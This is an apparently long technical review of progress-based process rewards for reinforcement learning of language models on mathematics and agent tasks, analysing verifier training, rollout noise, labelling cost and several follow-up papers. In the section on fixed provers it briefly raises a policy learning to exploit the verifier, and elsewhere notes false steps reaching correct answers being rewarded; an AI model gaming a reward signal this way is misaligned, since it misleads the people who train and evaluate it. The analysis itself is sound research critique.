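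Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. At each step of a solution, they predicted whether the final answer would be correct by checking whether a score exceeded a threshold. The combined score made fewer errors than Qπ at every step, especially early in the solution. This would be impossible if the predictions of Qπ were exact, because no rule that looks only at the text so far can predict the outcome better than checking whether the true chance of success is above one half. So the trained verifier must have made errors that the progress term partly corrected.

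The combined score's gain could also come from correcting errors in the verifier. According to the October 2024 version, the best-of-4 values came from the same predictions of Qπ, so the combined score added only the prediction for the previous prefix. If a verifier overrates everything that follows from a certain plan, both predictions are too high, and subtracting part of the earlier one removes some of the error. This correction would also raise Pass@N, so neither experiment shows how much of the gain is due to exploration. Repeating the search with values estimated from many rollouts would separate the two explanations, since there would be little verifier error to correct.

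Progress scores also helped without search. When Setlur and colleagues used them to re-rank 128 complete solutions from the 9B model, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step, accuracy was about 4 points higher than with the outcome reward model. That gain can't come from exploration, because both methods ranked the same solutions.

### Training results

The training experiments started with 2B and 9B models that had gone through a round of rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains on its own correct solutions. Setlur and colleagues then trained them with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, using a batch size of 32. The 2B model trained for 10,000 iterations and the 9B model for 5,000. Both used the fine-tuned 2B model as the prover, and α was again 5 for the 2B model and 3 for the 9B model.

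Across three random seeds, training with progress rewards gave an average accuracy on 500 MATH test problems of 25.8 percent for the 2B model and 55.7 percent for the 9B model, which is 11 and 15 points above the starting models. The reported gain over outcome-only training is more than 7 points for both sizes in the main text, but 6 points for the 9B model in the appendix. Accuracy differed by less than 0.3 points between seeds, so luck in the progress-reward runs is unlikely to explain the gain.

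The 500 test problems are a larger source of uncertainty. If the two training methods had been tested on separate sets of 500 problems, the margin of error on the gap would be about 5 points for the 2B model and 6 for the 9B model. Both were tested on the same problems, so the true margin is smaller. The gain is probably real for both models, but the evidence is stronger for the 2B model.

Training with progress rewards also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations for the 2B model and a fifth for the 9B model. Compute fell by a smaller factor because the verifier scored each of the roughly ten prefixes in a solution separately. Setlur and colleagues estimate that training the 2B model took 2.5 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations with progress rewards and 5.9 × 10¹⁸ without them, a factor of 2.4. Collecting the verifier's training data takes additional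 compute.

Most values of α from 0.5 to 6 improved on outcome-only training, so tuning α doesn't explain the advantage. Frequent rewards alone don't explain it either, because when the starting policy's Q values replaced the progress term, the training reward kept rising while test accuracy quickly fell.

The Pass@N results for the 2B model are the best evidence for the exploration argument. Progress rewards raised Pass@N by more than 7 points over outcome-only training at every N up to 128. If they had only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the gap should have narrowed as N grew, because a policy that solves a problem one time in five will almost certainly solve it within 128 attempts. From N = 64 onwards, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the fine-tuned model that both training runs started from. Setlur and colleagues suggest that outcome training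 had made its solutions too similar.

They also looked at test problems that the fine-tuned model had missed with best-of-256. The policy trained with progress rewards solved substantially more of these than the outcome-trained policy, with only 16 or 32 samples. This may not mean that it discovered entirely new solutions. Best-of-256 relies on a verifier to choose one answer, so the 256 samples may have included a correct solution that the verifier didn't choose. Also, a model that solves a problem 0.2 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts.

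The comparison with the outcome-trained policy controls for both of these effects if the two policies had the same help. According to the chart's caption, both used best-of-N sampling, but according to the text, the result came from the progress-trained policy combined with beam search. If the outcome-trained policy had no beam search, part of the difference comes from search.

The experiments show that progress rewards worked better than this outcome-only baseline, but not that useful steps in failed solutions were the reason. Less noisy credit could also explain the gain, since it alone let VinePPO improve on other outcome-based methods. Setlur and colleagues reply that a separate prover should give much larger gains than VinePPO's approach, but they base this on their theorem, whose proof contains sign errors, and on the hidden-sequence task. A more direct test would apply the progress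 term only to failed solutions in one run and only to successful solutions in another. If the exploration argument is right, most of the gain should come from the failed solutions.

The outcome-only baseline may also have been weak. The paper defines outcome-only training with an exact check of the final answer, but its compute estimate is based on a trained outcome reward model scoring each solution. If the experiments used that model, its scoring errors would have handicapped outcome-only training in a way that an exact check would avoid.

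It is also unclear how far the results extend. All the training and testing used MATH, the models date from 2024, and no answer could exceed 512 tokens. Current reasoning models write far longer solutions, in which they can notice and undo a bad step.

### A test with no initial successes

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* is an independent test of progress rewards, though not a replication of the MATH results. The researchers wrote their own implementation and estimated progress directly from rollouts. In their task, a graph has ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model must find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The base policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, never succeeded before RL training.

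Provers built from the base policy never succeeded either, so the researchers trained two better ones on smaller or mixed graphs. These solved about 65 and 85 percent of the hard problems, and gave non-zero progress scores about 50 and 60 percent of the time. Failed solutions now provided plenty of signal, but the base policy still solved no test problems. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space.

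If the researchers are right to suspect poor alignment, the fourth premise failed. But the provers may have been too strong. The experiment used best-of-4 versions of the two trained models, which would raise their success rates from 65 and 85 percent to 98.5 and 99.95 percent if all the problems were equally hard. Setlur and colleagues advise against provers this strong. The repeated characters also point to unstable training. The result shows that a frequent progress signal isn't enough, but it doesn't show what else is needed.

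On smaller graphs, where the base policy initially succeeded about 20 percent of the time, progress rewards solved the task, and so did outcome rewards alone. The implementation therefore works in at least some conditions. The researchers mention faster convergence only for VinePPO, so the result doesn't confirm the large savings in iterations on MATH.

The two studies are compatible because MATH contains problems of many difficulties. A model that fails on one problem still earns outcome rewards on others, and what it learns there may help it solve the harder ones. In the graph task, every problem was too hard for the model to solve.

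### Other approaches to unsolved problems

Adding easier problems to the training set finally solved the graph task. Outcome rewards were enough once half the problems had five branches of five nodes. Easier graphs with only two branches did not help, and the model trained with them often explored two branches of the hard graphs and then gave up. A mixture of all the available sizes worked, so the researchers recommend including every difficulty instead of trying to guess the right one.

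In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on mathematics problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 256 problems that it almost never solved, either alone or mixed with 256 problems that it solved about 30 percent of the time. The mixture brought faster gains at first, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on them alone. Mixing in problems with a 60 percent success rate gave even worse results. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency for training to keep improving the model on problems that already produce reward at the expense of those that don't.

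The difference probably depends on how much the easy and hard problems have in common. A procedure for searching a graph with five branches also works on one with ten, but a typical easy mathematics problem doesn't contain the idea needed for a hard one. When Qu and colleagues trained on one easy problem and one hard one, the easy problem interfered less if it was closely related to the hard one, although training on the hard problem alone was still faster.

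Attempts to make the model explore more were unsuccessful. An entropy bonus made its word choices increasingly random but left about as many problems unsolved as ordinary training did. Allowing larger updates on rare successes had much the same effect. Rewarding the model for at least one success in k attempts did worse as k increased. A similar objective also failed on the graph task, which is unsurprising because the best of k attempts earns no reward if all of them fail.

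Agrawal and colleagues instead use step scores only when every sampled solution to a problem fails. If the group contains both correct and incorrect solutions, training uses the outcomes alone. Errors in the step scores therefore affect training only where outcome rewards provide no signal. They report average accuracy gains of about 20 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model across six sets of problems.

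Agrawal and colleagues take their scores from existing process reward models, including Math-Shepherd, which rate each step in absolute terms, not by how much it changed the chance of success. Each step also gets credit for the scores of all later steps, which brings back the incentive to write longer solutions. Suppose every step scores 0.5, and a group contains two failed solutions, one with four steps and one with eight. Their first steps have totals of 2 and 4, compared with an average of about 1.9 over all the steps in the group. The opening of the longer solution therefore gets far more credit, although no step is better than any other. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the totals in a group equally doesn't affect their method, but extra steps change some totals more than others.

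Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, gives the model the beginning of a correct solution, usually written by a person, and instructs it to continue from there. Training alternates between problems with and without this hint. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the model never trains on the text of the hint.

Progress rewards can only reinforce useful steps that the base policy writes on its own, whereas a hint can supply a step that it would never have written. POPE also avoids the weakest premise of the exploration argument, because it reinforces a continuation only when the base policy has reached the right answer. It therefore can't keep rewarding the start of a method that only a prover can finish. It assumes instead that what the model learns with a hint will carry over to the same problem without one. Qu and colleagues suggest that this happens because models revisit earlier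 steps as they reason, and so pass through similar states with and without the hint.

On the hard training problems, hints raised the share solved within eight attempts by about 13 percent over the mixtures with easier problems. On recent competition problems, training raised the model's accuracy from 48 percent to as much as 58 percent with one attempt, and from 77 percent to as much as 83 percent with sixteen. The gains on competition problems include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have contributed, so the comparison on the hard problems is better evidence for the hints.

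## Estimating progress from rollouts: noise, cost and labels

The exact success probabilities behind a progress score are unknown, so Setlur and colleagues estimated them from rollouts and trained a model, called a process advantage verifier (PAV), to predict the estimates from text. The number of rollouts affects how reliable the scores are and how much compute the method needs.

### Building the verifier

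The procedure has four stages:

1. Sample complete "seed" solutions from the policy whose success rate the verifier will predict.
2. From each prefix of a seed solution, sample rollouts and record the fraction that end correctly.
3. Fine-tune a language model to predict that fraction from the text of the prefix.
4. To score a new step, predict Q with and without the step and subtract.

For a best-of-K prover, the verifier only has to predict the base policy's Q, from which the best-of-K formula gives the prover's Q. Setlur and colleagues trained every verifier from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, whatever the size of the base policy. They used 20 rollouts per prefix and collected more than 300,000 labelled prefixes for each base policy.

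A fixed budget can go towards more seed solutions or more rollouts per prefix. If solutions have ten steps, 640 rollouts are enough for 4 seeds with 16 rollouts per prefix or 16 seeds with 4. Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers on different combinations of the two and compared them in beam search. More seeds worked better on small budgets, and more rollouts per prefix worked better on large ones.

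The result for small budgets makes sense, since a verifier can't learn much about kinds of prefix it has never seen. The result for large budgets is more surprising, because a model that simply averaged the labels of similar prefixes would do best with as many prefixes as possible. Extra prefixes average out both the randomness of the rollouts and the differences between prefixes. The benefit of extra rollouts per prefix probably comes from some other part of the training.

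Setlur and colleagues also chose seed solutions with a "first pit" strategy taken from earlier work. They used part of the budget to find prefixes with a high Q, then looked at wrong solutions that continued from those prefixes. In each solution, they found the pit, which is the first step after which Q is zero. They added all prefixes up to the pit to the training data, with many rollouts each. Beam search worked better with verifiers trained on this data than on data from random seeds, especially when there were few seeds. One likely reason is that the strategy wastes no rollouts on steps after the pit, where every label is zero.

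However, a finite number of rollouts can't prove that Q is zero. If the true value is 0.05, there is a 36 percent chance that all 20 rollouts fail. On a hard problem, the apparent pit may therefore be a sound step from which the policy rarely reaches the correct answer.

### How noisy the labels are

With n rollouts, the standard error of an estimated Q is √(Q(1 − Q)/n), which is largest when Q is 0.5. Estimated progress is the difference between two such estimates. If the two estimates are independent and both probabilities are near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about √2 times as large.

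| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of Q | Standard error of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.05 |

The detour in the remainder problem lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4. With 20 rollouts from before the detour and 20 from after it, its estimated progress is positive about 21 percent of the time and exactly zero another 10 percent. With 200 rollouts from each point, it is positive only about 2 percent of the time. Many real steps change the chance of success by less than this, and halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

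Errors in neighbouring progress scores are also linked. If sampling noise makes the estimate for one prefix 0.1 too high, the step leading to it gets 0.1 too much credit and the next step gets 0.1 too little. These errors cancel when the two scores are added together, but remain when each step is credited only with its own score.

### What a trained model does to the noise

The verifier learns from hundreds of thousands of noisy labels, and its training loss favours predicting the average label of all the prefixes it can't tell apart. Its predictions can therefore be more accurate than the individual labels.

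Subtracting the predictions for two neighbouring prefixes can also cancel some of the error, because the prefixes share most of their text and a verifier that overrates one will often overrate the other. If each prediction has a typical error of 0.1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error in their difference is only about 0.045, compared with 0.14 if the errors were independent.

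But the same smoothing can hide real progress. Two long prefixes may differ only by one false line, and a verifier that fails to detect it will predict almost no change in the success rate. Enough rollouts from both prefixes would show the drop.

Another bias comes from how Setlur and colleagues balanced their training data. They sampled equally from prefixes with an estimated Q below 0.5 and prefixes with an estimated Q of 0.5 or more. Suppose three quarters of the labels are below 0.5, so that each higher label gets three times the weight of a lower one. A prefix with a true Q of 0.4 gets a label of at least 0.5 about 24 percent of the time. Because those labels count three times as much, the model learns an average of about 0.45. A prefix with a true Q of 0.2 almost never gets such a label, so its average stays at 0.2, and a step from 0.2 to 0.4 appears to make progress of 0.25. More rollouts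 per prefix would shrink this bias, which may partly explain why more rollouts helped on large budgets.

Bias is a more serious problem than random error in reinforcement learning, because random errors in freshly sampled estimates tend to cancel over many updates, whereas a verifier that overrates a certain kind of step will reward it every time. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that fitting errors limit their method. They suggest replacing the trained verifier with prover rollouts run during training or search, much as VinePPO does with the base policy.

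### Borrowing rollouts from the next step

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, tried to reduce the noise without sampling more rollouts. They proved that the plain success fraction has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on the same rollouts. Any improvement must therefore use other information, such as the rollouts already available from the next prefix.

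A prefix's value is the average value of the prefixes that might follow it. So if the policy sampled the next step, the estimate of the next prefix's value is also an unbiased, though noisier, estimate of the current prefix's value. Sun and colleagues' method, Compound Monte Carlo Sampling (ComMCS), combines the two estimates with weights that add up to 1.

If a prefix has a value of 0.5 and each point gets eight rollouts, the variance of the prefix's own estimate is 0.25/8 = 0.031. If the values of possible next prefixes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance of the borrowed estimate is 0.11. The best weighting of the two gives a variance of 0.024, equivalent to about ten rollouts. Sun and colleagues found the same gain of about 25 percent in a simulation. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the combined estimate is equivalent to about fourteen rollouts, so the method saves more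 rollouts when the choice of next step has less effect on the value.

The right weights depend on unknown quantities, so Sun and colleagues approximate the distribution of next values with a Gaussian and use the noisy estimates in place of the true values. As a result, the combined estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. They tested the method on 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step. When a verifier built on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose among 32 solutions, accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 23.6 to 25.8 percent. With a Qwen verifier, accuracy stayed at 29.0 percent. In beam search, the gains were 0.8 points for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Qwen.

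These improvements are in value labels, and progress labels might benefit less. If a prefix's new label gives a weight of 0.9 to its own estimate and 0.1 to the next one, the measured progress of the step between them shrinks by 10 percent on average. The method also combines poorly with the first-pit strategy, which selects solutions that went wrong. The next steps in those solutions are worse than average and would pull the labels down.

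### What the labels cost

Labelling more than 300,000 prefixes with 20 rollouts each requires about 6 million partial completions for one base policy. The 2B training run sampled 320,000 solutions, so labelling took about 19 times as many samples. If a partial completion is half as long as a full solution on average, labelling still required generating about nine times as much text.

The claimed sixfold gain in sample efficiency counts only solutions sampled during the reinforcement learning run. The gain saves about 270,000 solutions, far fewer than the 6 million completions used to train the verifier.

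Counting samples exaggerates the gap because rollouts don't update the model, so a rough count of operations is fairer. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. If rollouts and training examples average 200 tokens, labelling with a 2B model takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and fine-tuning the 9B verifier for 20,000 batches of 32 takes another 6.9 × 10¹⁸. The estimated saving in the 2B training run was 3.4 × 10¹⁸, so it would take about four such runs to save as many operations as labelling and fine-tuning used.

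Reuse is realistic, since the same 2B prover worked best for both the 2B and the 9B policy. An outcome-only run also requires labelling if it relies on a trained reward model, though not if it checks answers exactly. The gain in final accuracy may also justify the extra labelling.

Labelling can take fewer rollouts if the aim is only to find the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) notes that OmegaPRM uses binary search for this. OmegaPRM estimates Q in the middle of a wrong solution, then moves to the later half if any rollout succeeds and to the earlier half otherwise. A 16-step solution takes about four estimates instead of 16. The search assumes that a solution never recovers after its first error, and it leaves most steps unlabelled. A verifier can still predict Q for the unlabelled prefixes, but it has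 fewer examples of small changes in Q to learn from.

### Differences and ratios

Progress can be measured as a ratio instead of a difference. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it, calls the result relative progress, and labels the step as good if this ratio is at least 0.8. One model wrote the solutions and another completed the rollouts, so the second model was in effect a separate prover.

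Rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and from 0.60 to 0.65 are both differences of 0.05, but their ratios are 2 and 1.08. Ratios therefore give more weight to small changes on hard problems, as best-of-K provers do. However, a ratio has no upper limit as the starting value approaches zero, which makes ratios risky as direct rewards, but Zhao and colleagues use them only to produce yes-or-no labels.

They tested several rules on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The F1 score is high only if the model does well on both flawed and correct solutions.

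| Rule for labelling a step as good | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Q after the step is above 0 | 73.2 |
| Difference of at least −0.1 | 74.1 |
| Difference of at least −0.3 | 74.1 |
| Difference of at least −0.5 | 74.3 |
| Ratio of at least 0.1 | 73.5 |
| Ratio of at least 0.5 | 73.5 |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 75.2 |
| Ratio of at least 1.0 | 72.3 |

The strictest ratio may have done worst because the estimates are noisy. Suppose a neutral step leaves Q at 0.5, and Q is estimated from 64 rollouts before the step and 64 after it. The estimated ratio falls below 1 about 46 percent of the time but below 0.8 only about 11 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues use 128 rollouts on problems with a starting success rate below 0.1, 64 on most others and 32 on very easy ones. Even with 128 rollouts, the estimated ratio for a neutral step at Q = 0.05 falls below 0.8 about a third of the time.

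The ablation is only weak evidence that ratios are better than differences. The best ratio beat the best difference by 0.9 points, but the other three ratios did worse than every difference. Zhao and colleagues also compare their labels with labels from another language model and discard a whole solution if any label disagrees, which removes about 51 percent of the candidates. If the ablation included this filter, the choice of ratio or difference mainly affected which solutions were kept.

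How the verifier reaches its judgement mattered far more. GenPRM writes out an analysis of each step and runs code to check it before giving a verdict. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data to answer yes or no without this analysis scored 60.0, compared with 75.2 for GenPRM.

### Labels without rollouts

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid rollouts by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible final answers. Their score, CPMI, is high if a step makes the correct answer more likely and wrong answers less likely. For a question q, a step s, a correct answer A and wrong answers Ã, it is

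[log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − average of [log p(Ã | q, s) − log p(Ã | q)]

where the average is over four plausible wrong answers. If a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers that of a single wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is log 3 + log 2 ≈ 1.79. The wrong answers turned out to be essential. Without them, the average ProcessBench score of the trained verifier fell to 15.5.

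This score also measures change, but it measures the chance that the model gives the right answer immediately, without writing the remaining steps. A good first step may hardly affect that chance. Lee and colleagues found the scores noisy early in a solution, so they also tried a merged version that uses rollouts for the first step and CPMI for the rest. (The formula as printed compares each step with the bare question, not with the previous prefix, although the text describes a step-by-step change.)

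They labelled 80,000 solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset in several ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on each set of labels. The value labels used eight rollouts per prefix. The PAV labels added a progress term from a separate 1.5-billion-parameter prover with four rollouts per prefix. PRMBench, the other test of step judgements, covers flaws such as redundancy and inconsistency. The MATH column gives accuracy on 500 problems when the verifier picks the best of eight solutions.

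| Labels | Labelling time | Tokens generated | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from rollouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| PAV | 1.17 | 2.38 | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2 |
| CPMI | 0.16 | 0.02 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| CPMI with rollouts for the first step | 0.30 | 0.18 | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4 |

For 10,000 solutions, value labels required about 91 million generated tokens, while CPMI required about 1.6 million. CPMI reduced time less than token use because the model still has to process each step to calculate the probabilities.

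The accuracy results are more mixed. CPMI alone scored higher than PAV labels on PRMBench but lower on ProcessBench. The MATH scores of PAV and the two CPMI versions are within 2.2 points of each other, too small a difference to distinguish them on 500 problems. The training loss also had a large effect. A model trained on the same value labels with Li and Li's loss, which ranks steps against each other, scored 37.9 on ProcessBench, higher than any row of the table.

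The comparison is also somewhat unfair to PAV. With four rollouts per prefix, the standard error of the estimate of the prover's progress can reach 0.35. Even so, adding this noisy term raised the ProcessBench score by almost 9 points over value labels alone. The verifier must have averaged out much of the noise, although some of the gain could come from using a second model. Lee and colleagues didn't use any of these verifiers in reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether CPMI would be a good training reward.

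### Right answers reached through wrong steps

More rollouts make the estimated success rate more precise, but the estimate still counts correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. In the remainder problem, a model might claim that an odd number raised to an even power always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This is false, since 3² = 9 leaves 4, but it gives the right answer for 7¹⁰⁰. If every rollout uses the claim, the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 1, and the false step gets more credit than any step of the valid solution.

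*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 26 percent of the correct solutions in a sample from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model contained flawed reasoning, as judged by Claude. The researchers then used a process reward model to discard the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions. This removed 66 percent of the flawed ones, compared with the roughly 50 percent that discarding half at random would have removed. About 18 percent of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

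Labels that require only one successful rollout, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls hard estimates, make this error worse. If each rollout from a wrong step has a 5 percent chance of reaching the correct answer by luck, a hard estimate labels the step correct 34 percent of the time with eight rollouts and 96 percent of the time with 64. The fraction of successful rollouts averages 0.05 in both cases.

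*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares rollout labels with labels from a language model judge. The researchers kept only the solutions where both methods placed the error at the same step, about 40 percent of 860,000. A verifier trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. But the verifiers performed almost equally well at choosing the best of several solutions. False positives therefore matter much more for finding errors than for getting more correct answers.

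Part of the disagreement over "noisy" rollout labels arises because "noisy" is used for two different problems. Sun and colleagues mean random error from a small sample, which more rollouts would reduce. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on cleaning up such labels, attributes errors mainly to the limitations of the model that completes the solutions. It objects that the trained verifier only estimates that model's potential to reach the answer, but this is the intended quantity for a progress reward.

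Outcome rewards also reinforce false steps that lead to correct answers. Training on many problems helps somewhat, because a false rule that happens to work on one problem will lower the chance of success on others. It helps least when the training problems are so similar that the rule nearly always works.

### A fixed prover and a changing policy

A fixed prover has a definite success rate from any prefix, even one written by a much better policy, so in principle its progress scores remain accurate throughout training. But a trained verifier only approximates these scores, and it becomes less reliable as the policy's solutions diverge from the verifier's training data.

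For some policies, this mismatch exists from the start. Setlur and colleagues sampled the seed solutions for a PAV from the prover, so when the 2B prover guided the 9B policy, the verifier had been trained on a smaller model's solutions but had to score a larger model's. Training still improved the 9B policy, so the signal was still useful despite the mismatch, but nobody knows how much better an up-to-date verifier would have been.

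Running the prover during training would avoid the problem but would take a lot of compute. With ten steps per solution and 20 rollouts per step, the 320,000 solutions of the 2B run would need about 64 million rollouts, more than ten times as many as the original training data required. Using fewer rollouts per step would make each score noisier without biasing it.

Checking the verifier takes far fewer rollouts than replacing it. A developer could periodically take 500 prefixes from the current policy's solutions, run 20 prover rollouts from each, and compare the results with the verifier's predictions. That takes 10,000 rollouts, less than 0.2 percent of the original labelling, and measures the average error to within about 0.01. Checking the prefixes just before and after the highest-scoring steps would also show whether the policy had learned to exploit the verifier.

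## Progress rewards in long reasoning traces, agents and group-based training

Setlur and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, so their models had little room to try an approach, abandon it and start again. Later researchers have applied progress scores to models that reason for thousands of tokens, to agents that use websites and other tools, and to training with GRPO. In long reasoning, a drop in the chance of success may be temporary. For agents, the same action can have different results, and GRPO may rescale a step's score before using it.

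### Mistakes that the model later corrects

When a model can notice and undo its mistakes, making one only slightly lowers its chance of success. In the invented trace below, a model makes a plan, miscalculates and then corrects itself. The table compares its chance of success if it keeps reasoning with its chance if it has to stop and write an answer.

| Point in the trace | Success if it keeps reasoning | Success if it answers now |
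|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| After the plan | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| After the miscalculation | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| After the correction | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The plan, the mistake and the correction have progress values of +0.05, −0.07 and +0.17 if the model can keep reasoning, and +0.20, −0.25 and +0.55 if it must answer at once. Forcing the model to answer at once makes it a weaker prover, which in this example distinguishes the steps far better.

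But measuring progress by forcing an answer can also undervalue exploration. Suppose the model tests a method and finds that it doesn't work. Ruling out that method might raise its chance of success from 0.70 to 0.80 if it continues, without improving the answer it could give now. The test then earns no progress reward, although it was useful.

### Meta reinforcement fine-tuning

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, use a forced-answer prover to train reasoning models. They divide a model's reasoning into episodes at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" that interrupt the line of thought. After an episode, they can close the reasoning, tell the model that time is up, and see how often it answers correctly. An episode's progress is the change in this success rate.

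They first used forced answers to study a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with outcome rewards. Accuracy improved with each episode in solutions with 6 to 10 episodes, but in solutions with 41 to 45, further episodes often didn't help and sometimes made the answer worse. Taking a majority vote over several immediate answers from an earlier point worked better than letting the model continue. This suggests that much of the later reasoning was unproductive. However, the results are only indirect evidence about outcome training, because the distilled model learned by imitating R1's solutions.

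The theory behind the MRT method starts from cumulative regret, which is the gap between the best possible policy's forced-answer success rate and the trace's own, measured after each episode and summed. Suppose the best policy always succeeds. A trace whose success rate starts at 0.2 and is 0.8 after each of three episodes has a regret of 0.6. If the rate stays at 0.2 for two episodes and reaches 0.8 only after the third, the regret is 1.8. Total progress is 0.6 in both cases, but regret is lower when the progress comes earlier.

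Qu and colleagues say they can't minimise regret directly because they don't know the best policy. But the best policy's success rate doesn't depend on the model they are training, so with a fixed number of episodes, minimising regret is the same as maximising the sum of the forced-answer success rates, which are absolute values. Instead of maximising that sum, they add a progress bonus to the outcome reward. Their objective is almost the same as that of Setlur and colleagues, with prefixes drawn from the previous version of the model they are training.

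In the reinforcement learning version, the model first reasons for a random number of episodes. Half of the new rollouts from that prefix answer immediately and the other half continue reasoning. The algorithm normalises the rewards of all these rollouts together. If 40 percent of the immediate answers and 60 percent of the continuations are correct, the average reward is 0.5. Before any division by the standard deviation, the continuations receive an average credit of +0.1 and the immediate answers −0.1. If the two groups are equally accurate, both receive zero credit on average.

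The continuation receives a single score, so its episodes don't get separate credit. Qu and colleagues write that giving the bonus at the end of a trace should in theory be equivalent to giving it where it was earned, apart from greater variance. This is true for the progress of one episode, because later text can't change that progress. If the final reward added up the progress of many episodes, the intermediate success rates would cancel, as they do under summed credit.

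A second version trains the model on a filtered set of its own solutions. Qu and colleagues use 20 rollouts to estimate the forced-answer success rate after each episode. They select the prefix with the greatest total progress and keep it if the answer that follows is correct. Total progress is the current success rate minus a constant starting rate, so the selected prefix is also the one with the highest absolute value. This version therefore can't provide evidence that progress is better than value.

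The main reinforcement learning experiments used two 1.5-billion-parameter models that could already write long solutions. DeepScaleR trained on 919 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the distilled R1 model trained on 4,000 problems from NuminaMath. The table gives percentage accuracy with one attempt per problem. The last column also includes two other mathematics benchmarks.

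| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, before training | 42.8 | 36.7 | 83.0 | 54.5 |
| Outcome reward with GRPO | 44.5 | 39.3 | 81.5 | 55.0 |
| Outcome reward with length penalty | 40.3 | 30.3 | 77.3 | 50.8 |
| MRT | 47.2 | 39.7 | 83.1 | 55.9 |
| Distilled R1, before training | 28.7 | 26.0 | 69.9 | 44.9 |
| Outcome reward with GRPO | 29.8 | 27.3 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
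| MRT | 30.3 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues accurately describe MRT's gains as two to three times those of outcome training, but the difference between the two gains is only about one percentage point on average. They sampled 20 answers to each problem, which reduces the effect of randomness in individual answers, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

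The reduction in tokens is larger, since outcome training needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT to reach a given accuracy. MRT's answers were also slightly shorter on average, without the accuracy loss that the explicit length penalty caused. When Qu and colleagues forced the models to continue past the training limit of 16,000 tokens, to as many as 32,000, MRT still had the lowest regret. In further experiments, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters learned to find errors in their own solutions and backtrack, and MRT again needed fewer tokens than outcome training.

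These experiments don't isolate the progress bonus. MRT also has the model train from partly completed solutions and practise answering early, and it uses more training compute than the outcome-only baseline. A run with the same training setup and compute that rewarded the absolute forced-answer success rate instead would show whether progress itself matters. The experiments also don't test a separate prover, because the same model supplies both the reasoning and the forced answers. Qu and colleagues leave open whether their choice of prover is the best one.

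### Promise and progress for agents

An agent takes actions and observes the results, so when it searches for a flight, its next state depends on what the airline's website returns. Suppose its chance of success is 0.5 before the search. The search is equally likely to show an available seat, which raises the chance to 0.9, or a full flight, which lowers it to 0.3. The average after the search is 0.6, so the action's true progress is +0.1, but subtracting the success rate before the search from the rate after it gives either +0.4 or −0.2. This difference is right on average, but each time it reflects luck as well as the quality of the action.

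Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, avoid this complication by assuming that the environment responds predictably. Their reward model, also called AgentPRM, is meant to capture both an action's promise (its value score Q) and its progress. To explain why promise isn't enough, they describe an agent that must visit a login page before it can post a comment. The visit takes the agent away from the page where it will post, but because logging in is necessary, it doesn't lower the chance of success. An accurate value score would therefore already favour the visit, so the example shows a flaw in measuring distance from the goal, not in measuring value.

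AgentPRM predicts Q and has no separate progress score. Progress enters through its training loss, which penalises errors both in Q and in the difference between consecutive predictions. Suppose the correct values before and after an action are 0.5 and 0.6. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.7 are each off by 0.1, but the difference term doesn't penalise them because they get the increase right. It does penalise predictions of 0.6 and 0.5, which are also each off by 0.1 but show a decrease.

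If the labels are exact and the model can fit them, the extra term has no effect, because correct values always have correct differences. The term can help only by changing the errors of an imperfect model. Setlur and colleagues' search uses progress differently, adding a progress bonus to the value even when both are exact.

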